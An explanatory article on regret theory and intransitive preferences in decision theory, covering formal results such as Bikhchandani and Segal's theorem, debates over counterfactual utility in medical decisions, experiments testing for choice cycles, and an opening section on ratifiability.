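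*Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) traces this paradox to the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula. It also defends the preference, on the ground that businesses sometimes reward people for picking the probable winner. Someone who earns a bonus if their pick beats the alternative should choose D over E, E over F and F over D. But then the outcome that matters is the bonus, not the strength of the bar, and picking D gives a 60 per cent chance of the bonus against E and only a 36 per cent chance against F. As with the polite guest and the last apple, the cycle looks harmless once the outcomes are fully described. The preference is harder to defend for someone who will use the bar and wants a strong one, because it is difficult to see why that person should care how often one bar beats another but not by how much.

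### How the payoffs line up

The cycle among A, B and C depends on which payoffs occur together. If a separate die decides what each option pays, all nine combinations of payoffs are equally likely when the agent compares any two options. A paying 30 while B pays 10 is then as likely as A paying 10 while B pays 30, and the same holds for every other pair of payoffs. The regrets therefore cancel, and the agent is indifferent between all three options. An expected utility maximiser does not need to know whether one die or two will be rolled, because each option's expected utility depends only on its own payoffs and their probabilities.

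In the Allais paradox, the agent's second choice can depend on whether the two options are decided by separate draws or the same one. Suppose one draw from a hundred numbered tickets decides both. The safer option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, the riskier option pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and both pay nothing on the other tickets. The safer option is then better by 10 on ticket 1, and the riskier one is better by 3 on each of the next ten. These differences and their probabilities are the same as in the first choice, so the agent again takes the safer option, by 1 to 0.9, and the paradox disappears.

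Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan report that people follow expected utility more often when researchers lay the options out in columns that make the shared 89 per cent visible. They conclude that these people were not using regret theory, because its formula gives the same answer in either layout if the draws are independent. This conclusion is premature, because people who see the payoffs in matching columns may well assume that one draw decides both options, and in that case regret theory predicts the change.

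Researchers make different assumptions about how the options' payoffs line up. Bikhchandani and Segal define regret theory for options that share the same states, while *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which compares simple rules for choosing between gambles, treats independent draws as the standard convention in work on regret. Two researchers can therefore get opposite predictions from the same odds, and a prediction is incomplete unless it specifies which payoffs occur together.

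The dependence on matching also leads the agent to turn down better odds. If each of A's payoffs rises by 1, A pays 31, 11 and 21. It then has equal chances of 31, 21 and 11, while B has equal chances of 30, 20 and 10. The improved A stochastically dominates B, which means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some. Yet B's total against it is −121 + 361 − 121 = 119, so the regret-averse agent still prefers B.

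Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, showed that the theory in general requires such violations. The example suggests why. The agent strictly prefers B to an option with identical odds, so a small enough improvement to that option can't reverse the preference. Regret theory still respects dominance as defined at the start, because an option that does at least as well in every state has no negative terms in its sum.

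A defender can reply that an agent who feels regret has a reason to care about more than the odds, because the odds don't measure how bad each outcome will feel. That is reasonable if the agent will learn what the other option would have paid. But if it will never find out, as Savage pointed out often happens, there may be no regret to avoid, and the agent then gives up a better chance of a good payoff for no obvious benefit.

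### Fishburn's more general theory

The mathematician Peter Fishburn introduced a closely related theory, also in 1982, that starts from lotteries instead of states. A lottery is a list of prizes with their probabilities. In Fishburn's theory, the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q when φ(p, q) is positive, where φ is a function with two properties. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). It is also bilinear, meaning that the score for two lotteries is the average score for their prizes, weighted by the probability of each pair of prizes:

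φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y)

This is the regret formula with φ in place of ψ and with the lotteries drawn independently, so that p(x) × q(y) is the probability that p yields x and q yields y. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that the two theories coincide when the draws are independent. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) is the expected utility of p minus that of q, as *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) explains.

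Independent draws remove the cycle among A, B and C, since all three are the same lottery, but other cycles remain. The steel bars, for example, still form a cycle with φ equal to +1, −1 or 0. Blavatskyy shows that the more-likely-to-be-better rule is transitive for independent lotteries when only three prizes are possible, but can cycle when there are more.

Fishburn and LaValle's *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1987) combines the two approaches. Each option yields a lottery in each state. To compare two options, the agent applies φ to their lotteries in each state, then averages the results over the states. The model reduces to the state-by-state regret formula when each lottery has only one prize, and to Fishburn's original theory when there is only one state.

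### Menus of three or more

The 1982 formula compares options two at a time, and its rankings of A, B and C form a cycle, so an agent offered all three has no favourite.

Fishburn's answer was to let the agent randomise. The minimax theorem, a result in game theory, guarantees that the agent will consider some lottery over the options at least as good as every other. For A, B and C, the agent can give each option a one-third chance. Compared with A, for example, this lottery gains exactly as much when it selects B as it loses when it selects C. The same reasoning explains why a player of rock, paper, scissors does well to choose at random. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) applies such preferences to a market where people buy chances of receiving objects, and proves that the market always has an equilibrium, even if some buyers' preferences run in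 cycles.

Randomising requires some resolve, because once the draw has selected A, the agent would rather have B. If it can still swap, it has no reason of its own to stick with the result.

Another approach is to score each option against the whole menu, most obviously by adding up its totals against all the others. A, B and C then tie at zero, since each gains 200 against one rival and loses 200 to the other. Suppose the menu also contains G, which pays 0, 10 and 20. A dominates G, because it pays the same in states 2 and 3 and more in state 1. A gains 900 against G, B gains 700 and C gains 300. Adding G, which nobody should want, therefore breaks the tie in A's favour.

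To prevent manipulation, Quiggin later required that adding a dominated option never change the choice. He showed that on larger menus, regret in each state can then depend only on the agent's payoff and the best payoff available in that state. Under the squared version of the rule, the agent minimises its average squared shortfall from that best payoff. With two options, this agrees with the original formula. With A, B and C all available, the best payoff is 30 in every state, and each option's squared shortfalls add up to 500. Adding G does not change these totals.

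As with minimax regret, adding an option that is best in some state can change the agent's choice. A decoy that pays 60 in state 1 and nothing in the other states raises the best payoff in state 1 to 60. The squared shortfalls now add up to 1,400 for A, 2,000 for B, 2,600 for C and 1,800 for the decoy, so the agent chooses A. If the decoy pays its 60 in state 2 instead, the agent chooses B, and if it pays in state 3, the agent chooses C.

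Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993) gives axioms for two options that resemble those from which Savage derived expected utility, but without transitivity. Its axioms for larger menus build in menu dependence. Loomes and Sugden had already proposed a version for larger menus in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), and argued that an agent who follows it will neither cycle forever nor let a trader bankrupt it.

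## Whether regret-based preferences can be transitive

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that among preferences that are complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous, the regret-based ones are exactly those that maximise expected utility. Replacing the probability-weighted average with some other way of combining regrets therefore doesn't avoid the cycles unless the resulting preferences maximise expected utility.

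A preference is complete if the agent can rank any two options, counting indifference as a ranking. It is monotonic if the agent always prefers one option to another when it pays at least as much in every state and more in some. It is continuous if, roughly, a small enough change to an option can't reverse a strict preference.

The theorem uses a broad notion of "regret-based". As before, ψ(x, y) measures how the agent feels about getting x and missing y. To compare X with Y, the agent lists each state's probability and value of ψ. Bikhchandani and Segal call this list a regret lottery. The agent applies a function V to the list, and likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the result is zero or more.

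In the 1982 theory, V is the average. Here V can be any continuous function of the regrets and their probabilities, so it might exaggerate small probabilities or give extra weight to the worst regrets. The payoffs matter only through the regrets they produce.

### Why transitivity leads to expected utility

The proof starts by showing that a transitive agent of this kind is indifferent between options that offer the same odds of each payoff. In the previous section's three equally likely states, gamble A pays 30, 10 and 20, gamble B pays 20, 30 and 10, and gamble C pays 10, 20 and 30. An agent who chooses B over A gets 20 instead of 30, 30 instead of 10, and 10 instead of 20. Choosing C over B, or A over C, involves the same three substitutions in a different order.

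All three comparisons therefore have the same regret lottery, and V gives the same result for each. If the agent strictly prefers B to A, it also prefers C to B and A to C, which is a cycle. If it strictly prefers A to B, the cycle runs the other way. An agent that ranks the gambles without a cycle must be indifferent between them. This argument holds for any V, so it also explains why the more-likely-to-be-better rule produced a cycle with these gambles.

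Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, extend the argument to any two options that give the same prizes with the same probabilities. If the states are equally likely, the two options differ only in which state gives which prize, so reordering the prizes turns one option into the other. Repeating that reordering eventually leads back to the first option. Each step has the same regret lottery, so a strict preference at one step would hold at every step and create a cycle. If the probabilities are unequal fractions, splitting the states into smaller, equally likely ones allows the same argument. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

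In any state where two options pay the same amount, the regret is zero, whatever the amount. Changing a shared payoff therefore can't change the agent's preference. Savage called this condition the sure-thing principle.

Suppose the agent prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Both tosses share Z, so we can replace it with anything else without changing the preference. Replacing it with X shows that the agent prefers X to a toss between X and Y, and replacing it with Y shows that the agent prefers that toss to Y. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y. Mixing both options with the same third one therefore never reverses a preference. This is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and together with completeness, transitivity and continuity it implies that the agent maximises expected utility. Conversely, expected utility is the case in which ψ(x,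 y) is u(x) − u(y) and V is the average.

The theorem is awkward for regret theory's account of the Allais paradox, because it implies that a regret-based agent can make the popular pair of choices only if its preferences are intransitive. If a single draw determines what both options pay, an agent who takes the certain $1 million must also take the safer option in the second choice, because the regrets are the same. If its preferences are transitive, it must choose the same way when the options depend on separate draws, because each option's odds are unchanged.

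### The counterexamples and the repair

Proposition 1 of Bikhchandani and Segal's 2011 paper states the claim about options with the same odds. As printed, it assumes that the preference is transitive, continuous and regret-based, but not that it is complete or monotonic. Chang and Liu found two counterexamples to this version.

In one counterexample, V is −1 for every comparison, so the agent likes no option at least as much as any other, or even as much as itself. Its preferences are transitive only because it has none to form a chain, and they count as continuous for a similar reason. The agent is not indifferent between two options with the same odds, because it can't rank them. In the other counterexample, V is minus the average size of the difference between the two payoffs. This is zero only when the options have the same payoff in every state, so the agent can compare each option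 only with itself.

Both preferences are incomplete, so they refute the proposition as printed but not the main theorem, which assumes completeness. But the proposition is the first step in the theorem's proof, so the proposition had to be corrected. Bikhchandani and Segal agreed in *Errata* that it fails without completeness and restated it with all of the theorem's assumptions.

They also specified what they had meant by continuity, which the 2011 paper left undefined. If the odds of a series of options approach the odds of X, and the agent likes each option in the series at least as much as Y, then it likes X at least as much as Y. This definition makes the proposition trivial, because A and B have the same odds. A series that repeats A therefore counts as approaching B, and indifference between A and B follows immediately.

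The 2024 paper gives a more satisfying repair. Under its definition, a series of options approaches X only if their payoffs become nearly the same as X's in nearly every state. Repeating A doesn't approach B in this sense, so the proof needs the reordering argument, but the theorem still holds under the weaker assumption. Bikhchandani and Segal also show that an agent who meets these conditions respects stochastic dominance, unlike the regret-averse agent who turned down an improved version of A.

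Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, had already examined where the cycles must appear. If V is the average, an agent with one cycle has cycles close to every gamble, as the previous section explained, and also among gambles as far apart as we like. With other choices of V, an agent can have one kind of cycle without the other. In one of their examples, the agent's preferences cycle among similar gambles but are transitive among very different ones. In another, the agent maximises expected utility within every small neighbourhood of gambles and has cycles only among distant ones. The theorem therefore implies that a regret-based agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must have a cycle somewhere, but not that it must have one among the choices it is likely to face.

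### The condition that replaces transitivity

Regret theory keeps a weaker condition. Diecidue and Somasundaram's axioms for the theory replace transitivity with d-transitivity, where "d" stands for dominance. If X does at least as well as Y in every state, and the agent likes Y at least as much as Z, then it must like X at least as much as Z. The same holds if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y does at least as well as Z in every state. *Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (Liu, 2021) adapts these axioms to options with unknown outcomes.

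The 1982 formula meets this condition because ψ rises with the payoff the agent gets and falls with the payoff it misses. For example, the agent that squares differences prefers B to A, and A dominates the option G, which pays 0, 10 and 20. The agent therefore prefers B to G, as the condition requires.

With strict monotonicity, d-transitivity rules out a cycle of three options in which one dominates another, but not longer cycles of this kind. For example, A+, the improved version of A, pays 31, 11 and 21. A+ dominates A, yet the agent prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A+.

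### Transitive regret when the draws are separate

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan found a regret function that is transitive without reducing to expected utility, provided that a separate draw decides what each option pays. For some number a greater than 1, and up to a constant multiple, it is:

ψ(x, y) = a^(u(x) − u(y)) − a^(u(y) − u(x))

This function gives large differences more than proportional weight. As *Ultimatum game* (2023) explains, the exponential form works because it turns sums into products. The term a^(u(x) − u(y)) is a^u(x) multiplied by a^(−u(y)), so it splits into one part for each option. When the draws are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. After some rearranging, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher value of

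(average of a^u) ÷ (average of a^(−u))

Each option now has its own score, so the preferences can't cycle. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan use a theorem of Fishburn's to show that the only other regret function with this property is the proportional one, which this function approaches as *a* falls towards 1.

The agent can still make the popular choices in the Allais paradox. Suppose a^u is 1 for winning nothing, 10 for $1 million and 16 for $5 million.

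| Option | Average of a^u | Average of a^(−u) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 10.51 | 0.10525 | 99.9 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 1.99 | 0.901 | 2.2 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 2.5 | 0.90625 | 2.8 |

The agent takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

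This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to agents who also rank options that depend on the same events. Suppose one of a hundred tickets is drawn. S pays $1 million if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, and R pays $5 million if it is numbered 2 to 11. The agent prefers S to R, by 0.099 to 0.0975. Let R* offer the same prize at the same odds as R but depend on a separate draw. The agent is indifferent between R and R*, and prefers R* to S, as in the table. Including one pair of options that share a draw is therefore enough to make the agent's preferences cyclic again.

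Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, note that their theorem doesn't cover agents who rank only independent lotteries. They also question whether such agents would compare outcomes one by one. A gambler who loses at roulette is unlikely to think about each roll of the dice at the craps table, and more likely to regret not having played craps at all. The paper therefore lets the agent compare its prize with the other lottery as a whole.

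If the agent averages these regrets, its preferences are transitive exactly when they satisfy a condition called betweenness, which says that a random mixture of two lotteries never ranks above the better one or below the worse one. The exponential rule satisfies betweenness too. But separate draws don't guarantee transitivity, as the steel bars showed, and many of the options people choose between depend on the same events, such as two insurance policies that may cover the same fire or two companies' shares that may both fall in the same recession.

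### Counterfactual utility

Statisticians have recently had a similar debate about medical decisions. A counterfactual utility values a treatment partly by what another treatment would have done for the same patient. For example, a doctor who wants to "do no harm" may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let a patient die by withholding the drug when it would have saved them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends such utilities and treats regret as a special case.

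Gelman and Mikhaeil objected in 2025 with an example about Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose the two guns' outcomes are independent, and a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts for half as much as a life saved by choosing the other. The probability that the player would survive only with the safer gun is 6/42, and the probability that the player would survive only with the other gun is 5/42. Halving the first figure makes the more dangerous gun the better choice, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that this kind of weighting can make sense elsewhere, even with the same probabilities. A judge may decline to impose bail that prevents 14 per cent of defendants from being rearrested but causes the rearrest of 12 per cent, because the judge gives more weight to harm done by the state.

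Sawant and Stensrud raised a different objection in 2026, arguing that decisions based on counterfactual utilities can violate transitivity. For example, suppose 100 patients could each receive standard care, a mild drug or a strong drug. Ninety would survive whichever they received, and the other ten would fare as follows.

| Patients | Standard care | Mild drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
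| 3 | Survive | Die | Survive |
| 3 | Die | Survive | Die |
| 2 | Die | Survive | Survive |
| 2 | Die | Die | Survive |

The doctor scores each treatment by its survivors among these ten, minus any deaths that a weaker treatment on the menu would have prevented.

| Menu | Standard care | Mild drug | Strong drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and mild | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | | Standard |
| Mild and strong | | 5 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Mild |
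| Standard and strong | 3 | | 7 | Strong |
| All three | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 3 = 4 | Strong |

The first three rows form a pairwise cycle. This doctor violates even d-transitivity, because the strong drug saves everyone standard care saves and four more. The 1982 formula can't produce this violation, because it depends only on the payoffs and not on which treatment is stronger.

Koch and colleagues reply that the cycle appears only if we describe the options in too little detail. The mild drug scores 5 when standard care isn't available. It scores 2 when standard care is available, because choosing the drug then causes deaths that the doctor could have prevented with a weaker treatment. They therefore define preferences over full sets of potential outcomes, which include what each treatment on the menu would have done. They prove that an agent's preferences over these sets satisfy the standard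 axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Cycles can appear when we restate these preferences in terms of only the outcomes that actually occur, and so treat the mild drug as the same option on every menu.

This is the polite guest's defence again, with the same weakness. If the description of an option includes its alternatives, the three pairwise choices involve six options instead of three, and no pattern of choices could form a cycle. The result shows that the doctor's values are consistent, but not that the doctor's choices from different menus are sensible.

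Koch and colleagues describe a second, "context-dependent" projection that always yields a transitive ranking. The doctor in the example could get one by scoring every treatment against all three, even when only two are available. The strong drug would then always score 4, standard care 3 and the mild drug 2. But the doctor would be penalizing the strong drug for deaths that only an unavailable treatment could have prevented.

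In practice, a trial could show that 93, 95 and 97 per cent of patients survive under the three treatments, but not which patients would have survived under a treatment they didn't receive. The same survival rates could arise if the drugs harmed nobody, and the doctor would then choose the strong drug whenever it was available. Trial data can always evaluate a counterfactual utility only if it is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for each treatment's outcome. With two treatments, an additive utility ranks them as some ordinary utility would, because the counterfactual part is the same for both and cancels, just as a common benchmark does. With three or more, it can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would produce.

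## Whether people's choices show the predicted cycles

Regret theory is partly a claim about how people actually choose, so economists have looked for the cycles it predicts. They began with preference reversals, which psychologists had known about since 1971.

### Preference reversal

In the cases mentioned earlier, people choose a likely bet with a modest prize over a long shot at a large one, but set a higher selling price on the long shot. Far fewer people choose the long shot but set a higher price on the likely bet.

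Cyclic preferences would produce this pattern if, for example, someone preferred the likely bet to the long shot, the long shot to £4 for certain, and £4 for certain to the likely bet. This person would price the long shot above £4 and the likely bet below it.

The pricing itself could also be responsible. The psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein thought that people reason differently when they set a price than when they choose. Several economists blamed the usual procedure, in which the experimenter draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. An expected utility maximiser does best by stating the bet's true value, but someone with other preferences, even transitive ones, may not.

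Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, therefore removed the pricing and gave people only choices. The same pattern appeared.

### The 1991 experiment

Two years later, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) ran the fullest early test, reported in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*. Each of the 200 participants made twenty choices, fifteen of them between pairs of gambles drawn from five sets of three. Everyone held a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and at the end a roll of a die selected one choice to play for real. The same ticket determined the payoffs of both gambles in a pair, so participants could compare what the two would pay for each ticket number.

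One set had these payoffs in pounds:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 7.50 | 7.50 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent who squares the differences prefers B to A by 6.1 to 3.7, C to B by 4.8 to 4.4, and A to C by 10 to 2.4. Of the 100 people who saw this set, 28 chose in that cycle and one in the reverse cycle.

Across all ten sets, the predicted cycle appeared 169 times in 1,000 and the reverse cycle 35 times. The predicted cycle was more common in every set, and significantly so in seven. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the reverse direction, 11 in both, and 72 not at all.

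Loomes and colleagues compared the two directions because careless or indifferent people will sometimes choose in a cycle too. They reasoned that such people should cycle equally often in each direction. The comparison also answered an objection from the economist Charles Holt, who suggested that participants might treat the whole experiment as one large lottery. If they did, either cycle would give them the same one-in-twenty chance of playing each of A, B and C, so they would have no reason to favour one direction.

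### Event-splitting

People tend to give an outcome more weight when its state is described as two states. This effect, called event-splitting, could have produced the 1991 cycles without any regret. The £7.50 prize in gamble B filled two columns of the display when B was paired with A, but only one when B was paired with C, because neither gamble's payoff changed between those two columns. For the same reason, A's low £3 prize filled two columns when A was paired with B and one when A was paired with C.

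Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, worked out the effect with a model that gives extra weight to outcomes listed separately. The model assigns each gamble a single value, but that value depends on how the gamble is displayed.

| Choice | Values in the model | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 4.33, B 5.33 | B |
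| B or C | B 3.79, C 5.00 | C |
| A or C | A 5.01, C 5.00 | A |

This is the predicted cycle, although the model would never cycle if the displays stayed the same.

In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, Starmer and Sugden (1998) report four experiments that tested which explanation was right. They reproduced the original result, then redrew the displays so that each gamble had the same columns in every choice. In one set of gambles, A gave a 30 per cent chance of £18, B a 60 per cent chance of £8, and C £4 for certain. With the original displays, 12.2 per cent of participants chose in the predicted cycle and 2.2 per cent in the reverse. With the redrawn displays, the figures were 11.1 and 3.3 per cent.

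Cycles were less common, and less concentrated in one direction, when Starmer and Sugden described the two gambles separately instead of in a shared table. A regret theorist would expect this, because a shared table makes it easy to compare the payoffs in each state. But the result also means that the cycles depend partly on how the gambles are presented.

Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, was not convinced that Starmer and Sugden had ruled out event-splitting, because they showed each display to a different group of people. One choice looked identical in both displays, yet one group chose B noticeably less often than the other. The groups may therefore have had different attitudes to risk, which could have hidden an effect of event-splitting.

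Humphrey gave all versions to the same 80 people. Depending on the version, between 7.5 and 17.5 per cent chose in the predicted cycle and at most 2.5 per cent chose in the reverse cycle. The difference between the two was significant in eight of nine versions. Raising the payoffs by 75 per cent made little difference. Humphrey also compared choices that differed only in how the display divided up the outcomes, and event-splitting had a significant effect in two of 21 comparisons. Event-splitting may still have contributed to the cycles, since in two of the three groups of gambles the predicted cycle fell from 17.5 per cent to between 7.5 and 11.3 per cent once B's prize was no longer split in one choice and whole in another.

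Humphrey also doubted that regret was the cause. In many of the choices, participants would never learn what the rejected gamble would have paid, so they had little regret to anticipate.

### Separating cycles from mistakes

All these experiments relied on the assumption that mistakes produce both cycles equally often, and Birnbaum and Schmidt showed that this is wrong. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A, and therefore C to A. A single mistake, choosing A over C, produces the predicted cycle, while the reverse cycle takes two mistakes. If many people have this order of preference, mistakes alone will make the predicted cycle more common than the reverse. This order was the most common pattern in eight of the ten sets in 1991 and in all nine of Humphrey's versions, once in a tie.

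In one of the 1991 sets, 23 per cent of participants chose in the predicted cycle and nobody chose in the reverse. Birnbaum and Schmidt could reproduce these results by assuming either that 23 per cent of people had cyclic preferences, or that everyone was transitive but made mistakes on the three choices 1, 9 and 31 per cent of the time, so we can't determine from the 1991 data which is true.

They solved this by asking each question twice. Someone who makes a mistake on a choice with probability e will give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever gamble they prefer. The rate of switching therefore gives the error rate without assuming that anyone's preferences are transitive. For example, 73 of 313 American students switched between A and B, which implies an error rate of 13.5 per cent.

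Birnbaum and Schmidt used the gambles in the first table above, with prizes in dollars, and always displayed them in three columns to avoid event-splitting. They tested the American students and 103 German students, and also gave the German students the gambles with prizes of 18, 8 and 4.

| Group and gambles | Predicted cycle: first time, second time, both | Reverse cycle: first time, second time, both |
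|---|---|---|
| 313 Americans, first set | 25, 22, 2 | 20, 27, 4 |
| 103 Germans, first set | 6, 6, 3 | 7, 6, 2 |
| 103 Germans, second set | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |

Only two Americans showed the predicted cycle both times. With the error rates Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated, someone whose true preferences ran in that cycle would repeat it in about 39 per cent of cases. If 28 per cent of the Americans had such preferences, matching the share who chose that way in 1991, about 34 should have repeated the cycle.

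Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated that 3 per cent of the Americans had cyclic preferences in either direction, which was not significantly different from zero. For the German students the estimates were 7 per cent on the first set and 2 per cent on the second, both significantly above zero.

The financial incentives were weaker than in 1991. Only ten of the Americans could win a prize, and the Germans received a flat €5. But the weaker incentives probably don't explain the missing cycles, because earlier researchers had found preference reversals about as common with real incentives as without them.

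Similarly, few people repeated the cycle that comes from choosing whichever gamble is more likely to turn out better. Blavatskyy reported that cycle in about 55 per cent of participants in 2003, but they saw nine past results for each gamble instead of probabilities. Birnbaum and Schmidt suspect that this format was crucial.

### Choices tailored to each person

A defender of regret theory could reply that everyone in these experiments saw the same gambles. People value money differently, so gambles that make one person's choices cycle might not do so for another. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) therefore measured each person's preferences first. They tested 54 students in Rotterdam and excluded four whose answers suggested confusion.

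Baillon and colleagues began by finding a series of sums that each student treated as equally spaced. The student compared a one-third chance of €20, and €16 otherwise, with a one-third chance of a larger sum, and €11 otherwise. The larger sum that made the student indifferent became the next in the series. The researchers then replaced the €20 with this sum and repeated the procedure. Each increase made up for the same €5 loss in the other state, so under regret theory all the increases count equally. On average, the sums were €20, €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90.

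The study then measured regret aversion. In one question, students compared a 75 per cent chance of moving up one step on the ladder with a 25 per cent chance of getting a larger sum instead of €20. On average, they were indifferent when the larger sum was about €43. Under regret theory, the gap between €20 and €43 must then count for as much as three steps, although it is less than two steps on the ladder. By this measure, 35 of the 50 students were regret-averse.

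Finally, Baillon and colleagues used each student's own ladder to build fourteen sets of three gambles. One set, with the average sums and the gambles relabelled to match the earlier cycles, looked like this:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €61 | €61 | €76 |
| B | €46 | €90 | €61 |
| C | €76 | €76 | €46 |

The states are equally likely. B is two rungs better than A in state 2 and one rung worse in the others. C compares with B in the same way, and so does A with C, but the two-rung gap is in a different state each time. Regret theory therefore predicts the usual cycle for any regret-averse student.

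Averaged over the fourteen sets, only 4 per cent of students chose in the predicted cycle, and 6 per cent chose in the reverse cycle. Baillon and colleagues also simulated the same procedure with people who follow regret theory but make random errors. In the more realistic simulations, about half of the choice patterns were cycles.

The second stage probably measured something other than regret aversion, which would explain why so few students cycled even though most appeared regret-averse. People often give small probabilities too much weight, as the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky assumed in prospect theory. Someone who overweights a 25 per cent chance will be satisfied with a smaller prize, such as €43, without feeling any regret. In prospect theory, a gamble's value doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the theory doesn't produce cycles for gambles like these, which involve only gains.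 It also predicted the students' later choices better than regret theory did.

One weakness of the test is that Baillon and colleagues measured preferences with two-outcome gambles but tested for cycles with three-outcome gambles, and people may use simpler rules when a choice gets more complicated. Among the students with the clearest departures from proportional weighting, the more regret-averse did show more of the predicted cycles, but none of these students cycled in more than three of the fourteen sets.

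### Cycles in quick choices

When someone answers the same questions many times, their most frequent choices can also form a cycle even if they never have a cyclic preference. Suppose a person's mood varies between three orders of preference, A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, each a third of the time. They will choose A over B in two-thirds of the trials that offer that pair, and likewise B over C and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna reported evidence of cycles in 2018, and Birnbaum replied that a mixture of changing preferences and mistakes could explain it.

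In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) tried to use response times to determine whether people's preferences run in cycles. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so mistakes tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore accept that someone prefers X to Y only if the person chose X at least as often as Y within every possible time limit. The method assumes that errors average out to zero and that stronger preferences produce faster choices, but not that preferences are transitive.

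Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments, one with 60 participants who made 960 choices each and the other with 30 who made 200 each. One participant usually chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425, and the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450, but usually chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one. All three preferences passed the test, so the researchers count this as a real cycle. Another participant had a similar cycle that failed the test because the response times didn't confirm one of the three preferences.

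In the larger experiment, the method could establish every preference in 21 per cent of the possible cycles on average, and the median participant's preferences were cyclic in 20 per cent of those. In the smaller experiment, the figures were 54 per cent and 9 per cent. This is the strongest evidence so far that some people's cycles are more than noise.

The cycles found in people's choices are only weak evidence for regret theory. In the most frequent cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then chose a much larger prize with a much worse chance. Regret theory predicts cycles in this direction when the same random draw decides both gambles. But people might also cycle this way because they judge small trade-offs differently from large ones, whether or not they anticipate regret.

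### What people do and what is rational

Some people probably have cyclic preferences over some gambles, and the layout of a choice affects how often cycles appear. But when researchers controlled for mistakes or tailored the gambles to each person, few people showed the cycles that regret theory predicts. Birnbaum and Schmidt argue that anyone who thinks such theories describe more than 5 or 10 per cent of people now has to prove it.

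Birnbaum and Schmidt say that they do not consider whether cycles can be rational, and counting cycles could not answer that question. Most people might avoid cycles only because scoring each gamble separately is easier than comparing gambles state by state. If most people did cycle, they might all be making the same mistake, as many people do when they misjudge probabilities in the same way.

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, goes further and denies that there is one true theory of rationality that could make transitivity correct or incorrect. On this view, whether a model should include transitivity depends on the model's purpose. This is a sensible way to choose a model of shoppers or investors, but it is less helpful to someone who has noticed a cycle in their own preferences and wants to know whether to change them.

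## Ratifiability: whether a choice survives the news that it was made

Minimax regret and regret theory differ from expected utility in how they treat the gaps between options. Ratifiability differs from it in the probabilities it uses, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the state, as in Newcomb's problem.

Write V_X(Y) for the expected value of option Y, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it chooses X:

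V_X(Y) = Σ P(s given X) × v(Y, s)

Option X is ratifiable if no Y on the menu has V_X(Y) greater than V_X(X). To check this, the agent imagines having chosen X, updates its beliefs about the state, and considers whether it would now prefer another option. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes such an option as "optimal if chosen". When the choice gives no evidence about the state, as with the umbrella, updating changes nothing, and the ratifiable options are those with the highest expected utility.

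### Why Jeffrey wanted the test

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The first edition had set out evidential decision theory, which appealed to him partly because it didn't use causal notions. Newcomb's problem convinced him that the theory sometimes recommends the wrong option, and he hoped to correct it while keeping it evidential. Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, therefore counts ratificationism among the conservative revisions of evidential theory.

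An evidential agent compares V_X(X), the evidential value of X, with V_Y(Y), which is calculated from different beliefs about the state. The ratifiability test corrects this by comparing V_X(X) with V_X(Y), so that both values are calculated from the same beliefs.

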